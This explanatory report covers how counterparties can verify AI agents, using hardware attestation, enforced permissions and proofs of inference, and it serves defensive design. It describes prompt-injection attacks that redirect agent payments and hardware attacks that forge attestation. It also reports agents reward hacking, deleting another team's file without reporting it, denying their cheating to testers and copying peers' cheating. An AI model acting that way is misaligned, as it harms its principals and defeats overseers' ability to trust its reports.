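# Verifiable execution, enforced permissions and binding commitments for AI agents

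## What other parties need before they can rely on an agent

An AI agent is a program built around a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. It works in a loop, planning a step, acting, reading the result and planning again. The model produces only text, so to act it writes a request in a set format, for instance to pay an invoice, and a program outside the model carries it out. Such a request is a *tool call*. The agent's *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for. The *counterparty* is the other party to a transaction, which may be a person, a company or another agent.

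Some agents already negotiate or make purchases. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report by the research organisation Gradient Institute for the Australian government, describes agents from the company Pactum that negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within preset bounds. It also describes a Mastercard service, available in Australia since January 2026, that lets cardholders authorise an agent to complete purchases. Humans still negotiate for Walmart's suppliers, but Reid and colleagues regard agents on both sides as a near-term extension.

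A party dealing with an AI agent usually cannot inspect it and may have no reason to trust its owner. Three kinds of assurance can make up for that: evidence of what the agent ran and did, limits it cannot exceed, and promises that hold even when breaking them would be advantageous.

The example throughout is a single purchase. A company has assigned an agent to buy servers for no more than $10,000. The agent finds a good offer from a seller the company has never dealt with, and the seller also uses an agent. The seller wants assurance that it will be paid before it ships the servers, and the company does not want to pay for servers that may never arrive.

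### Four sources of failure

The agent may simply make a mistake. In an illustration by Reid and colleagues, a chatbot passes a travel request to a booking agent without specifying a departure airport or fare class. The booking agent fills the gaps with assumptions that are usually right, but in this case it buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. A purchasing agent could just as easily mistake the price of one server for the price of the whole order. Real mistakes have done more damage. A coding agent from Replit deleted a live production database, and an agent built on the open-source framework OpenClaw deleted the emails of Meta's alignment director.

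*Prompt injection* is text placed in material an agent reads that diverts the agent from its principal's instructions. It works because a language model receives both those instructions and the contents of a web page as text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. A product page for servers could carry a hidden line that tells purchasing agents to send payment to a different bank account. Such attacks are common where agents gather. Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment of Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, that counted 506 injection attempts in 72 hours. Prior vetting would not have been enough there, because a flaw let anyone edit existing posts without logging in.

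An agent can also work exactly as its maker intended and still fail its principal. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a family that hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a trip. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The company in the server purchase faces the same conflict of interest if it rents its purchasing agent from a software vendor that has a deal with one hardware maker, and it may have no way to notice the conflict.

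Finally, the operator, who controls the computers the agent runs on, may lie about what was run. The seller could advertise an audited agent but run an altered version or a cheaper model, or edit the logs after a dispute begins. Improving the agent does not solve this, because the operator can still misreport what ran. Reid and colleagues point out that a company cannot examine the design, configuration or current state of a counterparty's agent, and that each side's logs stay inside its own organization.

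### Three needs, and why none replaces another

Before relying on an agent, other parties need to know whether the agreed program ran and did what its operator claims. *Verifiable execution* leaves evidence they can check of which program ran, on what input and with what result. They also need to know whether the agent could have exceeded its limits. A *permission boundary* is a limit on the agent's actions that software or hardware outside the model enforces. Finally, they need to know whether a promise will be kept once breaking it becomes advantageous. A *binding commitment* either prevents a breach or makes its consequences bad enough that keeping the promise is the better choice.

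Suppose the seller has only the first kind of assurance, with flawless evidence that the company's agent is the agreed program, unaltered, and an accurate record of every step. The agent could still read a web page containing malicious instructions and send $40,000 to a stranger. The evidence would accurately record the payment but would not prevent it.

Enforced limits leave a different gap. Suppose software outside the model blocks any spending above $10,000. The agent pays $9,500 to a hardware maker that the agent's vendor favours, and reports that it compared twelve offers when it looked at only one. The limit has held, but the company cannot tell that the report is false.

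A binding commitment can even make matters worse when an agent exceeds its authority. Suppose a company authorises its agent to spend $10,000, but the agent places $40,000 with a third party that must release the money to the seller on delivery. This arrangement assures the seller of payment, but it also stops the company from taking back the extra $30,000.

Even with evidence and limits, the parties still lack a binding promise. Both sides may run the agreed programs and stay within their limits, yet the seller may keep the servers after the company has paid in advance. Game theorists call this the commitment problem. Reid and colleagues describe a version they call last-mile betrayal, in which an agent builds trust over repeated dealings, then defects when the stakes are highest. A perfect record of the seller's promise may be useful in court, but it does not ensure that the seller delivers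 the servers.

### Why good behaviour in tests does not settle the matter

Other parties can't be sure an agent will comply just by choosing one that is trained to behave well. Developers train their models to follow instructions and respect limits, but as Ciliberto and colleagues point out, this makes compliance more likely without guaranteeing it. How much more likely varies a great deal from model to model.

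On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures *reward hacking*, in which an agent takes a shortcut to appear successful, for example by tampering with the program that scores it or by crossing a boundary it should respect. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one such run, in which an agent assigned to free space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The test covers 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five repetitions of each variant. The table combines rates from Gray Swan and Faisal for nine of the 20 models.

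| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

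The individual figures are rough. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and the rates depend on which scenarios Gray Swan chose, so they do not predict how often a purchasing agent would cheat. But the differences between models are far too large for this imprecision to explain. A counterparty also learns little from the developer's name, since Google's models appear both at 8.0% and at 62.8%. A seller who cannot establish which model runs the company's agent could be dealing with one from either end of the table. A model that scores well on one hazard also may not score well on another. Faisal notes that Google's newest models were among the strongest against prompt injection, where the ranking was quite different.

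*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), similarly reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, GPT-5.4 took forbidden shortcuts in 14.1% of 475 runs of AISI's cybersecurity tests, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. Most of the models did not admit to cheating when testers asked them afterwards. An agent's own account of what it did is therefore weak evidence, and a counterparty needs evidence from another source.

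Even an accurate test result may not hold in the setting where the agent works. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, in which agents could see their teammates' submissions. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too, although agents of the same kind rarely cheated alone. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A test of a single agent would have missed this effect. The server purchase puts the company's agent in contact with another agent that nobody at the company has tested.

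People do business with strangers whose intentions they don't know because contracts and courts give those strangers a reason to perform. That reason is weaker for an AI agent, which is not generally a legal person that must answer for a breach. Ciliberto and colleagues add that even if it were, a legal duty alone would not give it a reason to care. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates changes to the agent from systems outside it, and compares them to driver training and traffic lights. Cities use both, but other road users can see only the lights.

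### Hashes, signatures and reference monitors

Most of the systems outside the agent rest on a few tools from computer security.

A *hash* is a short string of fixed length that a hash function computes from a file of any length. The widely used SHA-256 function produces a hash of 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single character gives an unrelated one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the company and the seller record a program's hash when they agree on it, either can later check whether a given program is the agreed one, but the hash doesn't show whether the program is any good.

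A *digital signature* ties a message to a key. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. To sign a message *m*, the signer uses the private key *sk* to compute a signature *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*), in practice usually from a hash of the message. Anyone with the public key *pk* can then run Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which accepts if *s* was made with the matching private key for that exact message. If someone changed "$10,000" to "$100,000" in transit, the check would fail. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed the message, but the key may have been stolen and the message may be false. The signature also doesn't reveal who owns the key, so a seller who wants to be able to sue someone needs what Chan and colleagues call identity binding, a verified link from the agent to a person or company.

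Signatures and hashes help establish what happened, but preventing an action requires a *reference monitor*, which is a component that checks every protected operation, that the agent can neither bypass nor alter, and that is small enough for people to examine thoroughly. For the server purchase, it could be a payment program that alone holds the company's bank credentials. The program keeps the total *S* of earlier payments and carries out a new payment *p* only if *S* + *p* ≤ $10,000. Without the running total, it would allow two payments of $6,000. If the agent also has the number of a company card, it can bypass the monitor by entering that number on the seller's website. An instruction in the agent's prompt to stay below $10,000 has none of the properties of a reference monitor, since it only influences what the model writes.

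Every such guarantee depends on a set of components working correctly, which security engineers call the *trusted computing base*. A component is "trusted" in this sense if the guarantee fails when the component fails, whether or not it deserves the trust. For the spending limit, the set includes the payment program, the operating system under it and anyone allowed to change the limit. The language model is outside the set, so the limit can hold even when an injection has taken over the agent. Ciliberto and colleagues, whose own design requires a machine-checked proof before each tool call, consider it normal in security that the parties need not trust each other, because they all rely on a public mechanism simple enough for any of them to examine. They trace the idea to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 work.

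### How the available controls shrink

Where agents interact determines who can install such mechanisms. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers of deployment by the minimum level of shared governance that binds the agents.

Under *singular governance*, one organisation runs every agent. If one department's agent bought servers from another department's agent, the company could set both agents' permissions, prescribe a fixed form for orders, read both sets of logs and reverse a faulty transfer. Trust would be based on the company knowing where both agents came from.

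*Federated governance* covers agents of several organisations that have accepted common rules, such as members of a marketplace or partners in a standing supply agreement. The company controls only its own agent. The agreement and whoever runs the shared systems provide the other controls: identity checks, message formats, records of past conduct, cancellation periods and arbitration. These controls are less complete than direct control. For example, two organisations can use the same order form and still mean different things by "deadline". Once a payment has gone to another organisation, the company cannot take it back on its own. Dispute procedures and legal action take people time, and continue long after the agents have finished.

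In *open environments*, no common authority exists. The company cannot oblige the seller to disclose which model it uses, and usually could not verify the answer. It can still limit its own exposure by deciding which strangers its agent may deal with, for how much money, and how strictly to treat everything they send as untrusted. Reid and colleagues judge that shared infrastructure that might show whether strangers are trustworthy, such as public registries of agents and their reputations, is largely immature. A single party can also attack it by posing as many independent agents (a Sybil attack).

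A company can move into a harder tier without deciding to. When a supplier starts to answer through an agent, a purchasing system designed for human suppliers now includes an agent the company does not control. The server purchase starts in the open tier, with an unknown seller and no marketplace to appeal to.

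## Using hardware to prove which program ran

The company in the server purchase controls the computer its agent runs on, including any software there that might report on the agent. Evidence that could convince the seller therefore has to come from a part the company does not control. The processor could be such a part, because its manufacturer can build in a secret key that the computer's owner should be unable to read.

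Such a processor can provide a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a protected area whose contents the machine's operator should be unable to read or change. Intel and AMD both make server processors with TEEs, and cloud providers rent them out as *confidential virtual machines*, in which the protected area holds a complete simulated computer. In ordinary cloud computing, the *hypervisor*, the program that divides a physical machine among customers, has full access to each customer's memory. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that AMD's chip encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a key the hypervisor never holds, and detects attempts to alter or swap the contents. The hypervisor can still stop the program at any moment, so a TEE cannot guarantee that the company's agent will stay online long enough to pay.

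### Remote attestation step by step

*Remote attestation* lets a distant party check which program a TEE contains. If the company's agent ran on an AMD chip, the seller could check the agent's program as follows.

1. When the operator starts the agent's virtual machine, a small security processor on the chip hashes the initial contents of its memory. Engineers call this hash, *m*, the measurement.
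2. The seller sends the agent a *nonce*, a random number *n* that nobody has used before.
3. The agent's program creates a key pair inside the TEE, with private key *sk* and public key *pk*. It then asks the security processor for an attestation report that includes a hash of *n* and *pk*.
4. The security processor signs the report *R* = (*m*, *v*, H(*n*, *pk*)), where *v* is the version of the chip's own firmware and H is a hash function. The signing key derives from a secret that AMD set in the chip's fuses during manufacture.
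5. The seller follows a chain of signatures from the report to AMD's public root key. It then compares *m* with the hash of the agreed program, checks that *v* is current, and recomputes H(*n*, *pk*).

The signature chain shows that the report came from a genuine AMD chip, not software imitating one. A matching *m* shows that the operator loaded the agreed program. The nonce shows that the report is new, so the company cannot reuse a report made before it switched programs.

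The report includes the public key because otherwise the company could start the agreed agent just to obtain a genuine report, then let a different program negotiate. It could do much the same if it created the private key itself and copied it into the TEE, because the other program could sign with the original. If the agreed program creates the private key *sk* inside the TEE and its code never releases it, only that program can sign with *sk*, so a purchase order that verifies under *pk* comes from the program whose hash is *m*.

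Comparing *m* with published code requires a *reproducible build*, meaning that anyone who compiles the source code gets exactly the same file. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post whose author works at the blockchain company Ritual, notes that Google publishes the firmware of its confidential virtual machines only in compiled form. Customers can confirm that Google's intended firmware is running, but they would have to reverse-engineer it to find out what it does. For developers who want to keep their software secret, *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes running an auditing program in a TEE. The auditor examines the private material and issues a certificate, and outsiders check the auditor instead of the software.

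### What has to be measured for an agent

The program that runs an agent's loop determines only part of its behaviour. The same program could behave very differently as a buyer if it had different model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or a different system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before any task). In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) also count adapters (small sets of extra weights that specialise a model), tools and other agents involved in a task among the components that matter. These components often come from different companies. Bodea and colleagues built a system called Omega, which runs many agents and their model in a single confidential virtual machine and links evidence about all the components in one chain.

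The chain starts with a small monitor program, which AMD's chip measures at launch. Omega hashes each further component as it loads and continues startup only if the hash matches a reference value stored in the monitor. The monitor runs at the chip's highest privilege level and the agents at a low one, so an agent controlled by an attacker cannot alter the measurements. Agents have no direct network access. Each message to a tool or another agent passes through a component that checks it against a policy and logs it.

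A graphics processor (GPU) does most of a model's computation, but an ordinary confidential virtual machine doesn't protect the GPU's memory from the hypervisor. Omega therefore uses an Nvidia H100 GPU in its confidential mode. The GPU produces its own attestation report, and Omega puts a hash of it in the main processor's report, next to the user's nonce and the hash of a public key. The user can then check that the reports, nonce and key belong together.

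Measuring everything for every request would be slow. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds, while attesting the input and output of one request took about 0.2 seconds. Omega therefore stores the measurements of parts that stay the same and adds fresh hashes of the request, the user's policy and the result. Using Tamarin, a program for verifying security protocols, Bodea and colleagues proved that a user who accepts the combined report has a result from a genuine Omega instance, even if an attacker controls the network. The proof assumes that the hardware's own attestation works.

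Sharing one virtual machine also makes Omega faster than giving each agent its own. A separate confidential virtual machine took about 18 seconds to boot, and AMD's chips support only about 500 of them per server. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, each step of an agent's work took 5% to 20% less time in Omega than in separate confidential machines, but 7% longer than in ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than in containers, a lighter form of isolation. The tested prototype lacked two of the design's main protections, the separation by privilege level and the measured startup. Bodea and colleagues estimate from a separate measurement that the privilege levels would add at most 0.03% to the total time, but nobody has timed the complete system.

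In the server purchase, Omega cannot verify which program the seller is running. It treats outside tools and agents as untrusted until it has measured and authenticated them, and an unknown seller's ordinary web shop gives it nothing to measure. Omega also assumes that a component will keep behaving as it did when validated, and does not defend against an attacker taking it over later.

### What confidential inference costs

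Running a trained model to produce output is called *inference*, and doing so inside a TEE is *confidential inference*. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured its overhead with Meta's Llama 2 models on two kinds of Intel TEE and on an Nvidia H100. Intel's SGX protects a single program, while its TDX protects a whole virtual machine. On one processor, SGX added 4.8% to 6.2% overhead and TDX 5.5% to 10.7%, compared with running the model unprotected. Part of TDX's overhead comes from the virtual machine itself, which added 1.8% to 5.4% even without protection. On the H100, throughput fell by 4.4% to 7.5%, with smaller drops for longer inputs and larger batches. For comparison, homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, can be up to 10,000 times slower.

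These small overheads apply to models that fit on one chip. When Chrapek and colleagues spread a model over two Intel processors, the overhead rose to between 12% and 24% for TDX and as much as 230% for SGX. The main causes were encryption of the traffic between the processors and software that placed data in the wrong processor's memory. The H100 has a more serious problem because it does not encrypt its memory or the direct links between GPUs. Traffic between several confidential H100 machines therefore has to go through their main processors, at about 3 gigabytes per second instead of 40. Nvidia's later B100 encrypts both, but Chrapek and colleagues could not find a cloud provider offering it in confidential mode.

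Bodea and colleagues later found that throughput fell by less than 3% on an H100 running an 8-billion-parameter model. The wait for the first piece of output rose from 23 milliseconds in an ordinary virtual machine to 31 in a confidential one, which would hardly matter in a negotiation over servers. Neither study included a model spread across several confidential GPUs, so their figures are weak evidence about the largest models.

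For small jobs, a confidential GPU may not be the cheapest choice. Chrapek and colleagues found that, with the smallest Llama 2 model and few simultaneous requests, the H100 cost up to twice as much per unit of output as an Intel processor with TDX. A single purchasing agent that handles one negotiation at a time is closer to this case than a busy chatbot service is.

### Attacks that forge the evidence

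Anyone who obtains a chip's attestation key can sign a report for any program, including one that never ran in a TEE. In 2025 and 2026, researchers extracted these keys from Intel and AMD processors.

Several of the attacks exploit the way server TEEs encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext until the encryption key changes. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes how attackers exploit this with an *interposer*, a device that sits between a memory module and its slot. They cannot decrypt the data that passes through it, but they can recognise repeated ciphertext.

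Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Poster: TEE.fail*, used repetitions in encrypted data to steal an Intel attestation key. To sign, the processor takes a secret number a few bits at a time and uses each group to fetch an entry from a table. The researchers recorded the encrypted form of every entry, then watched which ones the processor fetched. This revealed the secret number, which let them calculate the signing key after a single signature. The machine had Intel's highest trust status at the time.

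With the stolen key, Chuang and colleagues could produce valid attestation reports without any TEE. They also ran a workload unprotected and still passed Nvidia's GPU attestation by presenting a report from a GPU in another computer. Omega links the GPU's report to the main processor's, but this doesn't help if an attacker can forge the processor's report.

Earlier work put the cost of an interposer setup at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for less than $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a soldering iron. The attack also requires control of the operating system's kernel (Schneier on Security, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025), but an operator who wants to deceive a counterparty already has that control. Reported attack times range from three to about 15 minutes.

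*Battering RAM*, an attack by researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and two British universities, uses a device that costs less than €50. The device makes several memory addresses lead to the same physical location, which is a more active approach than TEE.fail's. AMD had added a startup check for this after an earlier attack, BadRAM, which needed only $10 of equipment according to SecurityWeek. The Battering RAM device behaves normally during startup and begins redirecting addresses later (The Hacker News, 2025).

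| Attack | Made public | Access needed | Equipment | What the attackers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Memory slots of a server with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Ability to corrupt or replay protected memory on Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | September 2025 | Memory slots of a server with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation key for SGX |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Memory slots of a server with the newer DDR5 memory, and its operating system | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation key for SGX and TDX; signing keys of a program inside an AMD TEE |
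| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse | May 2026 | Control of the server's software and firmware | None | Root secret behind AMD's attestation keys on EPYC Milan |

The AMD attack in the last row needs no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) demonstrates it on EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with this kind of TEE. AMD had designed its attestation keys so that a flaw in old firmware would not endanger newer versions. In simplified form, the key for firmware version *v* comes from hashing a root secret 255 − *v* times, so anyone with the root secret can calculate the key for every version. Old firmware receives only a value that has already been hashed more times, and because the hash can't be reversed, it can't calculate the keys of newer versions.

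Shen and Qin first used a flaw that AMD had briefly acknowledged in 2021 to run their own code on the chip's security processor. The root secret is stored in 256 fuses, each of which can be burned from 0 to 1 but never reset. AMD had blocked software from reading the fuses but not from burning them. To read each bit, they burn its fuse, restart the machine and compare the new attestation key with the old one. If the key has changed, the bit was 0; otherwise it was already 1. With all 256 bits, they can forge a report for any firmware version, so checking that *v* is current no longer protects the seller.

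The manufacturers have responded differently to the physical attacks and the software attack. Intel said in its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) that physical attacks of this kind remained outside what its products protect against, although the attack affects its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6. AMD took the same position, and according to SC Media neither company planned a fix. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot correct the encryption with a software update, which leaves existing chips vulnerable for as long as they are in use. AMD acknowledged the MilanLaunchy part of the software attack and published a security notice in May 2026.

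Asad and colleagues argue that the physical attacks confirm the manufacturers' original assumptions, since AMD's design always relied on the machine's host not to tamper with the hardware. They acknowledge that this divides trust oddly. In most clouds the host also operates the hypervisor, so users must trust a company with the hardware while distrusting its software. Chuang and colleagues object that many applications adopt TEEs to avoid trusting the operator. That objection is decisive for a seller when the buyer operates the machine.

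### Which hosts a seller can still rely on

If the company runs the agent on its own server, the seller should put little trust in an attestation report. The company has physical access and a reason to cheat, and the equipment needed to extract the signing key costs a tenth of the $10,000 purchase. Once extracted, the same key can sign false reports for every later deal. This weakens designs that rely on attestation so that it doesn't matter who the host is. Ciliberto and colleagues, for example, say that anyone may host the program that checks their agents' proofs, because the parties "check what runs, not who runs it".

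A neutral host offers much better protection. *Attestable Audit* recommends a third party with no reason to attack either side, and suggests large cloud providers because outsiders can hardly get into their data centres. A TEE there can still protect the agent from its owner, from other customers and from an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor. The seller has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the cloud provider's control of its buildings and staff. On EPYC Milan, the seller would also have to trust whoever controls the server's firmware, so a cautious seller would refuse reports from that generation.

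The seller also needs to know that the agent runs in such a data centre. Standard attestation reports identify a chip but do not show where it is. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* says that Google's published firmware, run on a private machine, produces a report indistinguishable from one made in Google's data centre. Microsoft's cloud adds its own signature. Google's standard confidential virtual machines had no equivalent when the post appeared, although Google was reportedly working on one. Intel had specified a way for any hosting company to sign for the chips it holds, but had not yet released the tools. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes another method, which matches the TEE's report with a second statement signed by the cloud provider. Chuang and colleagues mention a stricter option, in which the seller accepts only particular chips whose location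 someone has verified.

If several independent providers run the same program on the same input, a single honest one can expose a false result. But each provider holds the company's secrets, such as the highest price it would pay, so each additional host is another place where those secrets could leak. A party that trusts no host needs a proof of the computation that does not depend on hardware.

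### What a valid report leaves unproved

Even a genuine report from a well-guarded data centre only identifies the program, which Asad and colleagues describe as "identity, not behavior". If the agreed agent contains a backdoor, or mistakes the price of one server for the price of the order, the hash will still match. Attestation is more informative when the seller has other evidence about the program. For example, a seller who knows which model runs the agent could look up that model's cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests.

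Attestation also does not show that the agent's inputs are true. The hypervisor controls the devices that bring data into a confidential virtual machine, and Asad and colleagues note that the program inside generally cannot check directly what those devices return. Encrypted connections stop the hypervisor from changing a web page in transit, but the page itself may be false. If a seller advertises servers it does not have, a correctly attested agent will compare the false offer with the real ones.

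Prompt injection also works inside a TEE, because the malicious text arrives through a channel that the agent is supposed to read. Bodea and colleagues tested this with simulated tools and prompts containing hidden instructions, such as to buy a second item or add 1,000 to a transfer. Without Omega's policies, the model GPT OSS 120B made the malicious tool call in 98% of cases. With policies written for each type of attack, no attack succeeded, though for altered transfers this depended on a user refusing to confirm the payment. The policies only partly restored the agent's usefulness. The model made the correct tool call for 99% of prompts without an attack, 71% with an attack, and 81% with an attack and the policies in place.

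## Checking a model's computation without trusting the machine

A seller who distrusts the company's hardware can still check what the agent's model computed, because inference is arithmetic. The model multiplies its input by its weights and applies a few simple functions between multiplications. The provider (whoever runs the model) can supply a mathematical proof that it did this arithmetic correctly. Without such a proof, someone else who has the weights can repeat the arithmetic when a party disputes a result or for a random sample of responses.

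### Turning inference into equations

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, such as the private data behind it. For inference, the statement is *y* = F(*W*, *x*, *r*), meaning that the model with weights *W* produced the output *y* from the prompt *x*. The number *r* determines the random choices between likely *tokens*, the words and word fragments that a model writes one at a time.

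The provider first publishes a *commitment* to the weights, a short fingerprint that fixes them without revealing them. It can later open the commitment at chosen positions by giving the values there with evidence that they match the fingerprint. It also commits to the intermediate results of each run, and must then prove that the weights and intermediate results satisfy the equations that define the network.

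Most of those equations describe matrix multiplication, in which every entry of the result is a long sum. The *sumcheck protocol* lets a verifier check such a sum without adding up the terms. Suppose the prover claims that 2ⁿ terms add up to *S*. The prover treats the terms as values of a polynomial *g*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ), with one term for each way of setting the variables to 0 or 1. It then sums over every variable except *x*₁ and sends the resulting one-variable polynomial *s* to the verifier. The verifier checks that *s*(0) + *s*(1) = *S*, picks a random number *r*₁, and asks the prover to show that the sum with *x*₁ fixed at *r*₁ equals *s*(*r*₁). Each round removes one variable, so a sum of 32,768 terms takes 15 rounds. Finally, the verifier needs only the value of *g* at one random point, which it gets by opening the commitments.

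A prover that starts from a false sum has to send a false polynomial in some round. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a check at a random point will almost certainly detect the false one. In practice, a hash function generates the random numbers from the prover's messages, so the prover can send the whole proof at once.

Some steps are awkward to write as equations, such as softmax, which uses exponentials to turn a model's scores into proportions that add up to 1. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the usual solution, a *lookup argument*. A fixed table lists every permitted input with its output, and the prover shows that each pair it used appears in the table.

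Rounding needs exact rules, which ordinary models lack because their results vary slightly between machines. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) therefore converts the model to a version that uses only integers and fixes every rounding decision. The proof shows that *a* divided by 2ᵏ rounds to *c* by establishing that 0 ≤ *a* + 2ᵏ⁻¹ − 2ᵏ*c* < 2ᵏ. For 13 divided by 4, the middle expression is 3 if *c* = 3, but −1 if *c* = 4 and 7 if *c* = 2, so only *c* = 3 passes.

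The equations also use arithmetic modulo a prime *p*, here about 2.1 billion, in which two numbers that differ by a multiple of *p* count as equal. A dishonest provider could exploit this by giving a result that is wrong by exactly *p*. Solberg prevents this by proving limits on the size of every quantity, so that any equation that holds modulo *p* also holds for ordinary integers.

### What a proof costs

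Proofs of inference take much less computation than they did in 2024. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) estimated that proving a 2,000-token reply with an earlier method would take about 23 days, and checking the proof another 18. Newer systems prove a whole reply at once instead of proving the growing text again for every new token.

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype it built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the problem as substitution, where a routing service secretly uses a cheaper model or an attacker alters the reply on its way to the user. The table combines Solberg's results with figures for FlashProve from Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) and measurements of the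 older system zkLLM from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

| System | Model | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 s for one inference | 183 kB | 2.4 s |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 s |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 398 s for 16,384 tokens | 345.7 MiB | 40.2 s |
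| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | About 220 s for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 18.8 MB per request | 17 s |

Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token, though part of the gain comes from a newer GPU. FlashProve can handle a model as large as Llama 4 Maverick because the model uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. The start-up Attestable reports a speed similar to Sable's, 53 tokens per second for Google's Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, and much smaller proofs of 4.4 to 7.9 MiB. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Attestable's results are alpha, and its system accepts at most 16,000 tokens. Proofs are also possible without a GPU, but only for small models. Xia and colleagues list DeepProve at 86 tokens per minute for a model with 270 million parameters.

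Proving still takes far more computation than inference. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as Solberg's own software for running the integer model, and about 90 times as long as ordinary 8-bit serving. For FlashProve the factor is about 72, rising to 94 under the heaviest load. This is partly because AI chips are built for low-precision arithmetic, while proofs need exact arithmetic with larger numbers. A proof also has to account for every intermediate result. For 16,384 tokens, Sable commits to about 640 billion numbers, 20 times as many as the model has parameters.

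*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a June 2026 survey, concluded that such systems could not yet replace ordinary high-volume serving. That remains true at these prices for a busy chatbot, but a purchasing agent produces fewer and more valuable outputs. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. If the company's agent made 20 model calls of that length, proving them all would cost $1.28 and take 31 minutes on one GPU, which is little for a $10,000 order. Text length is a bigger obstacle. An agent that reads many web pages can exceed Sable's limits, since a 32,000-token sequence exhausted the memory of a 96-gigabyte GPU.

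### What the proof covers

FlashProve's default proof covers only one token, the model's most likely continuation. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but accepts some that were not the most likely choice. Solberg points out that a reply someone has cut short still passes as a shorter reply. In a negotiation, someone could cut "We accept your offer, provided that you deliver by Friday" to "We accept your offer". Sable proves every token and also that the reply ended where the model's stopping rule required. It covers random choices too, using a seed that depends on a number from the client, so the provider cannot try different seeds until it gets an answer it likes.

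In both systems, the proofs cover an integer version of the model, so they apply only if the provider runs that version. The integer version of Qwen2.5 rated the same token most likely as the original did at 86.3% of positions, and its *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher. The loss was smaller on tests of knowledge and school mathematics, where integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. A seller who relies on published safety tests should still check whether those tests used the integer version.

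Each of Sable's proofs reveals a little about the model's weights, so they are not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would be enough to reconstruct a secret model. Solberg therefore intends the current system for models with public weights. FlashProve hides the weights. Its commitment is computed once per model, which takes about 39 minutes, and then covers roughly 16 million requests.

Hidden weights make it harder to tell which model the proof is about. Anyone can recompute Sable's commitment from the public files and confirm that it belongs to Qwen2.5. If the model were secret, the seller would learn only that the same committed weights produced each answer. An independent tester could make the proof more useful by testing the committed model and publishing the results with the commitment.

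The software may also have errors. Anthropic's team proved the security of FlashProve's protocol in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and wrote a slow reference verifier in the same language. But Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match exactly. The prover has not been formally verified, though a faulty prover would mainly fail to produce valid proofs. A faulty verifier is more dangerous because it could accept an invalid proof.

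### Rerunning a disputed result

If most providers are honest, proving every answer wastes computation. Under dispute-based recomputation, a result stands unless someone challenges it within a set period. The provider may have to put down a deposit that it loses if the challenge succeeds.

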